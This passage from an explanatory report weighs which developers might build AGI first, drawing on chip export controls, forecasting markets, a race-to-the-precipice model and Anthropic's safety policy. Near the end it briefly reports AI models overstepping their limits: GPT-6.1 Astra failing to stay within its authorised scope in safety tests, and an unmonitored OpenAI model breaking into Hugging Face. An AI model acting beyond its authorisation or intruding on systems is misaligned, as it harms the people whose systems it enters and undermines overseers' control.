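Moonshot, a Beijing start-up, makes the Kimi models. In August, Kimi K3 was just behind Grok 4.6 on the Artificial Analysis index, and so close to the best American models available at the time. Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, makes the GLM models. IT之家 listed GLM 5.3 one place inside Arena's overall top 30 in mid-November, but the model had dropped out a week later. Neither company has Alibaba's income from other businesses.

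Chinese developers can now sell useful models cheaply. DeepSeek, which grew out of a hedge fund, charges $0.15 per million input tokens and $0.60 per million output tokens for V4.1 Flash, compared with $8 and $40 for Claude Fable 5.2. Xiaomi, which makes phones and cars, has its own low-cost Flash model that scores only 22 points below DeepSeek's in front-end coding.

ByteDance, which created TikTok, had its strongest November result in images, where its Seedream 5.5 entered Arena's ranking in 11th place, the highest of any Chinese model. Image quality is weak evidence of who will build AGI, but ByteDance also has hundreds of millions of users and plenty of money.

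Most of the strongest open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, come from China, so the lag between open and closed models is a reasonable proxy for China's. Epoch found that open models trail closed ones by about four months, which at the recent rate of progress is a little under five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, put the lag on cyber tasks at four to seven months.

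The real lag is probably longer, because both estimates compare models that outsiders can test, and OpenAI and Anthropic have kept some of their best models private.

### What do export controls change?

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, though it has tightened and loosened the rules since then. Nvidia responded by designing slower chips that it could still sell there. One of them, the H20, can do about 15% as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100, but its memory is slightly faster, so it's much better at serving a finished model than at training a new one.

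Chinese developers own far fewer chips than their American rivals. At the end of 2025, the five largest American owners had 71% of the world's AI compute. The other 29% was split among Chinese companies, SpaceX, smaller cloud companies and everyone else, so all of China's developers together probably owned less than Google, which had about a quarter of the world's total.

Chinese developers can use more chips than those figures include. Epoch AI leaves smuggled chips out of its estimate for China and notes that Chinese companies can also rent computing power abroad.

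China makes its own AI chips, including Huawei's Ascend line, but it can't easily make enough of them. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the Dutch government doesn't let it sell them to China. Two South Korean companies and one American company make all the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, according to Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*. Taiwan's TSMC does about 90% of the advanced packaging that joins memory and processor.

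China controls other parts of the supply chain. It produces about 99% of the world's primary gallium, a metal used in some chips. It began requiring export licences for gallium in 2023 and banned sales to the United States in 2024. Gallium is a tiny part of a chip's cost, so a higher price would hardly matter to manufacturers, but Akimitsu points out that they couldn't make those chips without it.

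China's models can be only months behind despite a chip shortage because published methods and distillation, which export controls don't stop, let a follower use less computing power. A single training run also needs only a small part of a large country's chips, so a company can still build a strong model even if it has fewer chips left for research and customers.

The controls would matter more if AI began to do most AI research, because the leader could then use its extra chips to run more experiments. Suppose an American company is four months ahead and its research becomes five times faster. A Chinese rival reaches the same point four months later, but because it has fewer chips, its research becomes only three times faster. A year after the leader sped up, the rival is about seven months behind, and the capability gap has grown from four months of progress at the original pace to 36.

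A chip shortage makes it hard for a Chinese company to pass the leaders, even if it can stay close behind. The shortage would matter less if Beijing pooled its companies' chips in a state-run project, or if China had time to build up its own chip industry before AGI arrived.

### Why do counts of frontier developers differ so much?

By number of models, AI development is spread across many organisations and China is slightly ahead. Chinese organisations released 79 of the 164 frontier models in Epoch's data for 2025 and American ones released 68, according to Akimitsu.

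Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index. It squares each company's share of a market, adds up the squares and multiplies the total by 10,000:

HHI = 10,000 × (s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …)

Akimitsu finds that developers' shares of the frontier models released in 2025 give a score of around 490 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index of market concentration, about the same as 20 companies with equal shares. A monopoly scores 10,000 and four companies with equal shares score 2,500. American competition authorities call a market highly concentrated above 1,800.

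That score gives every model on the list the same weight, so a small, cheap model counts as much as GPT-5, and a developer can raise its share by releasing several versions. The score may be useful for judging whether customers have a choice, but it can't show how many companies might build AGI.

The field looks much narrower when measured by capability or compute. Only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google held the Epoch Capabilities Index record between March 2023 and September 2026. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) estimates that about 90% of training compute in 2023 went to models that used at least a tenth as much as the largest one.

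In July 2026, Chinese models accounted for about 66% of activity on OpenRouter, a service that gives software developers access to many companies' models, and American models for 33%. But Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, had already rejected OpenRouter as a measure of open-model use because its user base is limited and its figures favour models that are hard to get elsewhere.

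Longpre and colleagues counted downloads from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models. Among models created between August 2024 and August 2025, Chinese models received 17.1% of downloads and American models 15.8%. Most of the rest went to models from individuals and from online groups with no single country. The counts exclude closed models, including OpenAI's and Anthropic's flagships.

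### How many newcomers do forecasters expect?

The number of very large models will rise quickly, but that doesn't mean more companies will build leading ones. Kumar and Manning forecast how many models will exceed given amounts of training compute, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single arithmetic calculations. By April 2025, about 30 public models had used more than 10^25 FLOP and two had used more than 10^26.

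| Models released by the end of 2028 | Median forecast | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 FLOP | 165 | 103–306 |
| Above 10^26 FLOP | 81 | 45–148 |

Kumar and Manning first project the computing power that all AI work will use, which grows about 4.1-fold a year in their median case. They assume that training released models takes 40% of it in 2025 and 2026 and 30% in 2027 and 2028. They then divide that training compute between large and small models, following the 2017–2023 pattern. In a similar projection, Epoch AI projects 10 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030.

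A fixed threshold gets easier to cross every year, so these totals mostly reflect the growing supply of chips. Kumar and Manning's other forecast is more useful for judging the race. They expect only 14–16 models a year to come within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far, with no clear growth between 2025 and 2028. The number of developers should be smaller, since one company can release several such models a year.

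Even that forecast may be too high. It assumes that more developers will train at the largest scale, and Kumar and Manning give xAI, Inflection and Mistral as examples of newcomers. But Microsoft hired most of Inflection's staff in 2024 and SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, which left Mistral as the only independent competitor of the three.

Metaculus' *Number of New Leading AI Labs* (2024) asks how many new labs will become leading ones before 2030 and within two years of their founding. By June 2026, forecasters gave a 49.8% chance to none or one, 32.9% to two or three, and 11.9% to four or five. The forecast had hardly changed since November 2025, but only a few dozen people took part, so small changes wouldn't mean much.

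The 50% chance of at least two new leaders, which sounds high for such an expensive business, may reflect a low bar for counting as a leader. *Long list of AI questions* defines a leading laboratory as one that has recently done a training run within a factor of 100 of the largest ever, and Metaculus may be using that definition. A company could meet it with 1% of the leader's compute and no realistic chance of building AGI first.

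The two-year limit also rules out Safe Superintelligence, which was founded in June 2024 and had passed the limit by the summer of 2026. It wouldn't count even if it built the world's best model in 2027.

### The new laboratories

*The Neolabs Are a Bet Against Superintelligence*, by the forecasting company FutureSearch, estimates when six well-funded young companies will first have a frontier model. FutureSearch counts a model as frontier if it ranks in the top five on a recognised index or, for a developer that keeps its models private, if independent experts credibly judge it to be that good. The forecast ranges run from the 10th to the 90th percentile.

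| Laboratory and founder | Money raised | Compute at end of 2028 (median) | First frontier model (median) | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence (Ilya Sutskever) | about $8 billion | 0.29 GW | April 2031 | November 2027 – July 2039 |
| Reflection AI (Misha Laskin) | about $4.6 billion | 0.12 GW | October 2031 | June 2028 – never |
| Thinking Machines (Mira Murati) | over $2 billion | 0.9 GW | January 2032 | July 2028 – June 2041 |
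| Ineffable Intelligence (David Silver) | $1.1 billion | 0.16 GW | October 2036 | August 2029 – never |
| Discovery Loop (Jeff Dean) | first round still open | 0.21 GW | January 2038 | June 2029 – never |
| AMI Labs (Yann LeCun) | about $1 billion | 0.028 GW | June 2039 | September 2030 – never |

The compute forecasts are low by the leaders' standards. OpenAI had 1.9 GW at the end of 2025, and even Thinking Machines, which has the highest forecast of the six, would have less than half that at the end of 2028.

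Safe Superintelligence is the hardest to judge because it doesn't plan to release products. Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, runs the company, which has about 50 people. Nvidia invested $5 billion in July 2026 and gave it priority access to its next generation of chips. FutureSearch puts Safe Superintelligence's chance of having a frontier model by November 2027 at about 10%, the highest of the six for that date.

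Thinking Machines, led by OpenAI's former chief technology officer, has released models and sells tools to businesses. Its first model, Inkling, debuted in 13th place on the Artificial Analysis index. An Nvidia deal should give the company at least a gigawatt of new systems, starting in early 2027. FutureSearch thinks Thinking Machines could become a great business without ever having a frontier model.

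Reflection AI has been hiring quickly and had about 230 people by the autumn. Its first open-weight model, Beam 1.0, came out on 16 October and scored 30 on the Artificial Analysis index, below the 54 needed for fifth place. The company rents its chips from SpaceX for $150 million a month, and either side can cancel with 90 days' notice. The rent alone would use up all the money Reflection has ever raised in about two and a half years.

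The other three are trying something different from the usual large language model (LLM), a model trained mainly to predict text. Silver, who led DeepMind's work on the Go program AlphaGo, wants systems to learn from their own experience because he thinks human data will run out. LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, is building "world models", which learn how an environment behaves and how actions change it. Dean, previously Google's chief scientist, wants to automate research, and Discovery Loop may do so with other companies' models.

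FutureSearch concludes that OpenAI or Anthropic will have built superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, before any of the six has "anything serious". Its own dates make that less certain, because it reports having predicted superhuman AI for around 2031, the same year as its median forecast for Safe Superintelligence's first frontier model. Still, a model that ranks fifth in the world in 2031 wouldn't make its developer first to AGI.

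### Could a new method upset the order?

LLMs may lack something that AGI needs. LeCun believes nobody will reach human-level AI by building on them, and the models Hendrycks and his co-authors tested couldn't keep learning after training. If LeCun is right, the three could spend hundreds of billions of dollars on chips and still fall short, and a small laboratory with a better idea could pass them. FutureSearch's forecasts would give little warning of this, because they rely on high scores on tests designed for today's models.

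A much smaller company has overtaken an established one before. Google's researchers invented the transformer, but OpenAI used it to build ChatGPT and had a large public lead by the time Google responded.

The usual reply is that the three would adopt the new method. They employ many of the people best able to understand it, and they have the chips to use it at a larger scale. DeepSeek matched OpenAI's reasoning models in four months, with fewer chips and without a published description of the method. A big company can also invest in a promising laboratory or hire its staff. Google has already invested in Ineffable Intelligence and Discovery Loop.

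A newcomer would therefore have to get from discovery to AGI before anyone copied its method. Secrecy would help, and a company of 50 people that releases nothing can keep secrets more easily. The newcomer would also need a method that uses very little computing power. OpenAI is building towards 10 GW, about 35 times FutureSearch's median forecast for Safe Superintelligence's capacity at the end of 2028. A method ten times as efficient as today's would be a historic discovery, but on those figures it would still leave Safe Superintelligence behind OpenAI, even before OpenAI learned to use it too.

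A small company could manage without that much efficiency if its discovery also automated AI research. It might then improve its method faster than rivals could copy the original. But it would still need chips to test its ideas, and it would be competing with companies whose research had also sped up.

The reply is a good reason to think an outsider is unlikely to win in the next two years, but it is less convincing for the 2030s. If AGI comes by 2028, the outsider with the best chance is probably Meta, followed by SpaceX, because they already own the chips and need only a better model. If LLMs stall and AGI takes another decade, China could have a much larger chip industry by then, and the new laboratories would have had time to test their methods.

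## What probabilities do forecasters give each developer?

Forecasters on the site Metaculus give OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind together about an 80% chance of building AGI first. Their favourite is Alphabet, Google's parent company. Forecasts differ much more on when AGI will arrive than on who will build it first, so the chance that one of the three builds it by the end of 2030 could be anywhere from 6% to 46%.

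### Who will be first, according to Metaculus and Manifold?

Metaculus and Manifold both have a question about which developer will build AGI first. Metaculus asks its users for probabilities and scores them for accuracy. On Manifold, people bet play money, and the price of each answer serves as its probability.

| Date | Site | Alphabet | OpenAI | Anthropic | The three together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
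| April 2025 | Manifold | 20% | 31% | 16% | 67% |
| Later in 2025 | Metaculus | 34.6% | 21.2% | 18.2% | 74.0% |
| 21 November 2025 | Metaculus | 35.2% | 21.5% | 17.7% | 74.4% |
| November 2025 | Manifold | 24% | 29% | 12% | 65% |
| 7 June 2026 | Metaculus | 33.1% | 21.6% | 26.4% | 81.1% |

Metaculus opened its question on 7 August 2025. The November and June figures appear in the list of similar questions beside another Metaculus question, *Will a major AI lab claim in 2025 that they have developed AGI?* (RyanBeck, 2024).

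Anthropic's probability rose by almost nine percentage points between November and June, while OpenAI's stayed the same. Alphabet's fell by only two points, so most of Anthropic's gain came from developers outside these three, whose combined probability fell from 25.6% to 18.9%. In June, forecasters gave "Other" 10.5%.

The number of forecasters rose from 61 to 78 over the same months, but some of the original 61 probably changed their forecasts too. If none had, and Metaculus had taken a simple average, the 17 newcomers would have had to give Anthropic about 58% on average to produce the whole change. Metaculus gives recent forecasts more weight, so the figure needed would be lower.

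The June split dates from two days before Claude Fable 5 came out, so it also predates GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 and Anthropic's stock-market listing. By 26 October, 98 people had made a forecast, but Metaculus did not show the updated split in its index of questions that day.

The index includes forecasts of an 87% chance that a for-profit company will build the first AGI and an 11% chance that a government project will. Yet Metaculus forecasters expect a government effort on the scale of the Manhattan or Apollo project to start around February 2028, well before their median date for AGI. These forecasts are consistent if governments fund such a project and company researchers do the work.

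OpenAI and Microsoft, which count as one answer, were the favourite in Manifold's market *Who Will Be the First to Reveal Human-Level AGI?* To win, a developer must publicly show an AI that matches the median professional in at least 95% of the remote jobs that existed in 2024. If nobody has done this by 2030, the market pays out on the developer that has made the most progress.

The fallback rule may well decide the outcome. Manifold's *By which years will AGI be released (Hendrycks definition >95%)?* gave a 44% chance in December 2025 that customers would have access to such a system by 2030. If human-level AGI is about as likely, the market is more likely than not to resolve to the developer that merely looks furthest ahead. OpenAI's 29% therefore partly reflects its chance of having the best reputation at the end of 2029.

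The market also has a rule for partnerships, which matters because Google owns part of Anthropic. If Anthropic led the research and Google only supplied money and chips, Anthropic would win. If neither clearly led, Google would win because it comes higher on the list of answers.

### What do the other markets pay out on?

People bet real money on Kalshi and Polymarket, the two largest prediction markets, but the best-known AI bets there aren't about AGI. DeFi Rate describes the two that ran in November 2026. Polymarket users bet on which company would have the best AI model at the end of the month, so a bet on Anthropic paid out if any eligible Claude model came first. Kalshi users had to pick the specific model, so a bet on Claude Opus 5.5 lost if Claude Fable 5.2 came first.

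A trader who bet on Google in the Polymarket contract was predicting a ranking a few weeks away. That bet could be certain to win even if Google had a poor chance of building AGI, or the reverse.

Both sites have also taken bets on whether OpenAI will announce AGI. In an article apparently from late 2025, The Information reported that their prices implied an 11–15% chance of an announcement in the following year. These bets pay out if OpenAI claims to have AGI, whether or not it does. Such a claim can also be ambiguous, as Brockman's was when OpenAI released Astra.

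In May 2026, Manifold's *AI Singularity (props)* had separate bets on whether each of several companies would officially claim AGI before 2027. Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI each stood at 14% and Google DeepMind at 12%. Only 11 people had traded. Because more than one company could make the claim, these percentages don't measure each company's chance of being first.

Another market, Manifold's *Will AGI come from a company whose primary product...*, covers companies that mainly sell access to their model through an API, which lets customers' software use the model directly. Traders gave this group 67% in April 2026. The market's rules list OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's Gemini business as examples, but the group includes any other developer whose main product is access to a model, so the traders were less confident in those three than Metaculus forecasters were two months later. The market's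 definition of AGI, a single model that can solve any task a human can, is stricter than most.

### How much are these forecasts worth?

The Metaculus question on which company will be first has only 98 forecasters, compared with about 1,900 for the site's question on when general AI will arrive. The equivalent market on Manifold had about 60 traders in November 2025. Meta's probability there had risen from 1.2% to 6% since April, but a few bets can cause a change of that size in such a small market.

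Forecasters also have little reason to keep their answers up to date. The Metaculus question closes on 31 December 2075, so someone who stopped updating in 2025 may not find out for decades whether they were right. Betting real money would encourage more care, but traders would have to leave their money in the market for years, which may be why Kalshi and Polymarket concentrate on rankings and announcements.

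The markets have different favourites. The Information found two Manifold markets that favoured Google DeepMind, while the "human-level AGI" market favoured OpenAI. Different definitions or different groups of traders could explain this, but prices alone can't show which.

Disputes over definitions could continue after AGI arrives. Metaculus' question on when general AI will arrive requires the robot assembly test and three others, but a developer need not pass them in public. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* reproduces the rules, which allow three ways to settle the question:

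- someone demonstrates a system that meets all the criteria
- the developer makes a "confident credible statement" that an existing system can meet them
- a committee of the question's author and two AI experts decides by majority vote

The date that counts is the day the public first learns about the system and its abilities. A company that kept AGI secret for six months could lose to a rival that built its own later but announced it sooner. If the question about which company will be first follows the same rules, its forecasters are predicting whose AGI will become public first.

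Forecasters have a mixed record even on narrow, one-year questions. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares predictions for 2025 with what happened. The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, started at 72% and reached 81%, below the median forecast of 88%. On Cybench, a cybersecurity test, forecasters underestimated progress. Both questions had exact criteria for settling them, unlike the question of who will build AGI first.

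Because of these weaknesses, a five-point gap between OpenAI and Anthropic is almost no evidence of which is more likely to build AGI first. The forecasts are better evidence that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind together have most of the probability and that none of them has more than half.

### Why do forecasters favour Alphabet?

Alphabet led in every copy of the Metaculus forecast, although its models held the Epoch Capabilities Index record on only 3% of days between March 2023 and September 2026. Forecasters seem to pay little attention to that record. Google's Gemini 3 Pro took it on 18 November 2025, and three days later Alphabet's probability was 35.2%, up only slightly from 34.6% earlier.

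Alphabet's 33.1% may partly reflect how long forecasters expect AGI to take. At the time, Metaculus forecasters expected general AI around December 2032. Over six years, owning chips and a profitable advertising business may matter more than having the best current model.

Google DeepMind's robotics work could be another factor. It would help the company with the model car test, which Metaculus users may have in mind when they forecast who will be first.

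Exame's *Qual empresa está mais próxima da AGI, segundo papers e patentes* (March 2026) found no consensus in papers or patents on which company was nearest to AGI, but reported that many analysts saw a slight advantage for Google DeepMind. They pointed to its robotics, a score of about 45% on the abstract reasoning test ARC-AGI, and AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules.

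Google's ARC-AGI advantage has not lasted. By October, Metaculus forecasters expected the best score on ARC-AGI-2, where Google had led, to reach 96.5% before 2027. OpenAI had the highest-ranked model on the newer ARC-AGI-3 in September.

The record also understates Google's strength, since Google took only about 100 days to pass OpenAI's o1 and GPT-5. But it fell further behind in the first half of 2026.

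Alphabet is a reasonable favourite if AGI arrives in the 2030s. If AGI arrives in 2027 or 2028, Alphabet's money and chips would have less time to make a difference, and its chances are probably lower than the Metaculus forecast.

### When do forecasters expect AGI?

The Metaculus forecast date for general AI moved sharply during 2026. The range in the table runs from the 25th to the 75th percentile of the forecast, based on the quartiles in Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* (2020). The October 2025 median comes from Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* (2020).

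| Date of copy | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|
| 20 October 2025 | October 2033 | — |
| 7 June 2026 | December 2032 | — |
| 20 June 2026 | February 2033 | March 2029 – June 2041 |
| 26 October 2026 | November 2030 | March 2028 – October 2036 |

After hardly moving for eight months, the median came forward by more than two years between June and October.

Stored copies of the Metaculus forecast can be misleading. One dated November 2025 gives a median of November 2031, two years earlier than the median in the October copy. But it shows only 1,421 forecasters, while the October copy shows about 1,800. Metaculus was therefore displaying an older forecast, and the apparent sudden change in the median never happened.

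An easier Metaculus question, about "weakly general" AI, does not require a robot. Its median was September 2027 in the October 2026 copy. Forecasters expected superintelligence about 28 months after weakly general AI, or around January 2030, which is ten months before their median for general AI. Adding medians from separate questions is not strictly valid, and the superintelligence question had only 357 forecasters. Still, the order suggests that some forecasters expect the robot test, or another part of the stricter definition, to delay general AI.

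The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects faster progress. It first predicts when a company will have an "automated coder", meaning AI so useful that the company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using it. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. They cited faster growth in METR's time horizons and the sudden usefulness of coding agents.

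In August, the AI Futures Project added a forecast based on coding uplift, the number of times faster AI makes a company's software engineers work. No help at all is an uplift of 1, so the method tracks uplift minus 1 and assumes that it doubles at a steady rate. If u is today's uplift, U is the uplift an automated coder would give and d is the doubling time in months, the wait is

d × log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1))

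Kokotajlo estimates an uplift of 2 today, an uplift of 20 for an automated coder, and a doubling time of five months. These estimates imply 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in about May 2028.

The answer depends heavily on today's uplift, which nobody has measured well. Anthropic's staff estimated their uplift at about 4 in an April survey, and the growth in their estimates suggests a doubling time of about three and a half months. Using both figures cuts the wait to nine months. Kokotajlo treats 1.04, from a METR study, as roughly the lowest plausible uplift. With that figure and his own doubling time, the wait would be 44 months, ending in early 2030.

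The group's forecasts based on time horizons and on revenue gave similar dates. The agreement makes Kokotajlo somewhat more confident, although the same people chose the inputs for all three. Brendan Halstead, their co-author, thought the model's forecast was overconfident and lowered its 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 to 60%.

The AI Futures Project defines AGI as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and expects it to arrive later than an automated coder. Its forecasts assume that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible, so they leave out any delay from government action or an industry-wide slowdown.

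In March 2025, Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, with abilities that match or exceed those of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* found no other AI company with an official date and expressed scepticism about Anthropic's. By early December 2026, Anthropic had not announced such a system, though the forecast period had not ended.

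Surveys of experts give much later dates. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) surveyed AI experts and superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If it arrives by then, the experts' median year is 2050 and the superforecasters' is 2047. Under the survey's demanding definition, AGI must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation.

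An older survey shows how much the wording of a question matters. In October 2023, 2,778 AI researchers gave a 50% chance that AI would be able to do every human "task" by 2047, but gave the same chance for every human "occupation" only by 2116. As *Even after GPT-4, AI researchers forecasted a 50% chance of...* points out, an AI that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, so the researchers evidently understood the questions differently. The survey also predates the first reasoning models.

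These surveys cover when AGI will arrive but not who will build it. The markets on who will be first are small, and much smaller than the surveys, but multiplying the two kinds of forecast gives a rough idea of each company's chance of building AGI first by a given year.

### The chance that one of the three builds AGI by 2030

The calculation is

P(one of the three by 2030) = P(AGI by 2030) × P(one of the three is first, given AGI by 2030)

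"By 2030" here means by the end of that year. Only some of the forecasts give a figure for that date, so the others need an estimate:

- Metaculus' October median falls in November 2030, which puts the chance by the end of the year at about 51%. For the June copy, a straight line between the 25th percentile and the median gives 36%.
- The 2023 survey gave any-task AI a 10% chance by 2027 and 50% by 2047. A straight line between those points gives 16% by 2030.
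- The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave roughly a 40% chance by 2050, which is half of their 80%. A straight line from zero in mid-2026 gives about 7.5% by the end of 2030.

The table uses 81% and 90% for the second part of the calculation. The three companies' combined probability on Metaculus was 81% in June 2026. The 90% figure allows for the possibility that their chances are better if AGI comes early.

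| Arrival forecast | AGI by the end of 2030 | One of the three, at 81% | One of the three, at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, October 2026 | 51% | 41% | 46% |
| Manifold, Hendrycks definition, December 2025 | 44% | 36% | 40% |
| Metaculus, June 2026 | 36% | 29% | 32% |
| AI researchers, October 2023 | 16% | 13% | 14% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026 | 7.5% | 6% | 7% |

Whether Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind builds AGI this decade depends mainly on whether anyone does. The estimated probability that one of them will varies about sevenfold depending on which forecast of AGI's arrival is used. Raising their combined chance of being first, if AGI is built, from 81% to 90% adds at most five percentage points.

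Their share should be higher if AGI comes soon, because an outsider would have less time to improve its models or get more chips. FutureSearch's earliest median date for a new laboratory's first frontier model is April 2031, which is after the period this report covers.

A share of 90% by 2030 is compatible with the lower overall figure on Metaculus. In June its forecasters gave AGI about a 36% chance of arriving by then and a 64% chance of arriving later or never. If the three had 90% of the early cases, their share of the rest would have to be

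(81.1 − 0.36 × 90) / 0.64 ≈ 76%

So forecasters could think the three very likely to win an early race and still leave outsiders about a quarter of a late one.

The split between the three may also depend on when AGI arrives. Multiplying the June shares by the 51% chance of AGI by 2030 gives Alphabet 17%, Anthropic 13% and OpenAI 11%. These figures probably favour Alphabet too much, because its money and chips help most if AGI takes longer, and Anthropic and OpenAI had the strongest models in late 2026.

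For AGI by 2030, a better guess is to split the 90% evenly among Alphabet, Anthropic and OpenAI. Each company would then have about a 15% chance of building it by that date if the October Metaculus forecast is right, and about 2% if the Forecasting Research Institute's is. This split would still be consistent with the June shares if Alphabet had 35% of the cases where AGI arrives later, Anthropic 24% and OpenAI 17%.

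## Do close rivals make developers less careful?

In theory, close rivals give a developer a reason to cut corners, and the safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all let them respond to what rivals do. But in 2026 several developers slowed down while their rivals were within weeks of them. OpenAI halted some of its most advanced training twice and dropped a planned release, and in November its newest model still ranked alongside Anthropic's at the top. The pauses were short and mostly followed accidents, so they are weak evidence of what a company would do if caution meant losing the race.

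### A race in which caution costs speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team chooses how careful to be, and more care makes it slower. Only the winner's care affects the chance of a disaster. The model uses five quantities:

- n is the number of teams.
- c is a team's capability, or skill at building AI. Each team gets a random value between 0 and µ.
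- µ sets how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. If it is low, a weak team can win by dropping its precautions.
- s is the level of safety a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety).
- e is enmity, from 0 (a team doesn't mind who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

The team with the highest c − s wins, where c is its capability and s is its safety level. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Each team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams, and a disaster at 0. Armstrong and colleagues then find the Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own safety level.

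If every team knows how capable the others are, the most capable team wins, and its caution depends on how far ahead it is:

s = (lead over the second team) / e, up to a maximum of 1

Suppose enmity is 0.5 and the leader is 0.1 ahead. The leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, which means an 80% chance of disaster. The second team could catch up only by cutting its own safety to 0.1, which would give it an expected value of 0.1. Letting the leader win is worth 0.2 × 0.5, also 0.1, so the second team has no reason to try. If the leader took any more care, the second team would gain by overtaking it. With a lead of 0.5, the leader could take every precaution and still win.

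### A case with three teams

Take three teams, with µ at 1 and enmity at 0.5, and suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All three choose the same level of safety:

s = µ / (e × n) = 1 / (0.5 × 3) ≈ 0.67

At that level, a team that cuts its safety by 0.01 raises its chance of winning by 0.01. Winning is worth about 0.33 more to it than a rival's win, so it gains 0.0033. But it would have won a third of the time anyway, and in those cases a disaster is now 0.01 more likely, so it also loses 0.0033. These cancel out, so no team changes its safety level, and the chance of disaster is 33%.

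The table gives the chance of disaster for this case and a few others, calculated from the formulas in *Racing to the Precipice*.

| Teams | Enmity | µ | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know everyone's capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 3 | 0.5 | 1 | 33% | 63% | 53% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 67% | 75% | 75% |
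| 3 | 0.5 | 3 | 0% | 7% | 22% |

Less enmity always lowers the risk. A higher µ does too, because shortcuts then bring less advantage. Adding teams usually raises the risk, except when µ is high and each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. With µ at 5 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to 1.3%.

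Surprisingly, the race is safest when teams don't know how strong they or their rivals are. A team has reason to take risks if it knows it is weak, or to hurry if it leads and knows a rival is close. In 2026 the three companies were somewhere between the last two columns, since each could test its rivals' released models but not their internal ones.

Enmity between the companies probably varies. Google owns part of Anthropic, so it would profit if Anthropic won. OpenAI has no stake in either of its main rivals and depends more on investors who want it to win.

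### What the model leaves out

The percentages are not forecasts, because nobody has measured µ or enmity for real companies and the model assumes that a team with no precautions is certain to cause a disaster. If a careless developer would probably avoid one, the risks would be much lower, though the direction of each effect could still be right.

The model also leaves out customers. A company that sells AI agents needs customers to trust the agents with their files and passwords. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) that GPT-6.1 Astra did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in those tests. That is a safety problem, but it would also make Astra a worse product. Some safety work therefore improves performance, whereas every precaution in the theoretical model slows a team down.

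Regulators and courts can also affect how careful developers are. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, said the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. He also alleged that OpenAI's culture put growth and rapid development ahead of safety. If he is right, competition did make OpenAI less careful. But the lawsuit also gives every developer a financial reason to be careful.

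Finally, each team in the model makes one decision and knows how much risk it is taking. Real developers can stop, fix a problem and start again, and they can misjudge the danger. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, said the company wasn't monitoring the AI model that broke into Hugging Face because it had underestimated what the model could do. Constantin (2026) calls this "the awkward part" in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. A company in less of a hurry might have monitored the model anyway, but the mistake doesn't prove that OpenAI was racing.

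### Anthropic's promise to pause if it is ahead

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a safety framework, a published policy on which safeguards dangerous capabilities require. Until February 2026, Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, committed the company not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever other developers did.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February and dropped that unconditional promise. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it doesn't commit to following the industry-wide recommendations on its own. It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

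*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, gives another reason for the change. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could force Anthropic to adopt very costly safeguards or even pause. Anthropic therefore had an incentive not to declare this, which could have misled the public about the risk.

The version in force since July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), has an appendix on competitors. It makes Anthropic's commitments depend on who else is close:

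| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match its model | Delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that every close competitor can make such an argument | Match or exceed their protection, and delay until it does |
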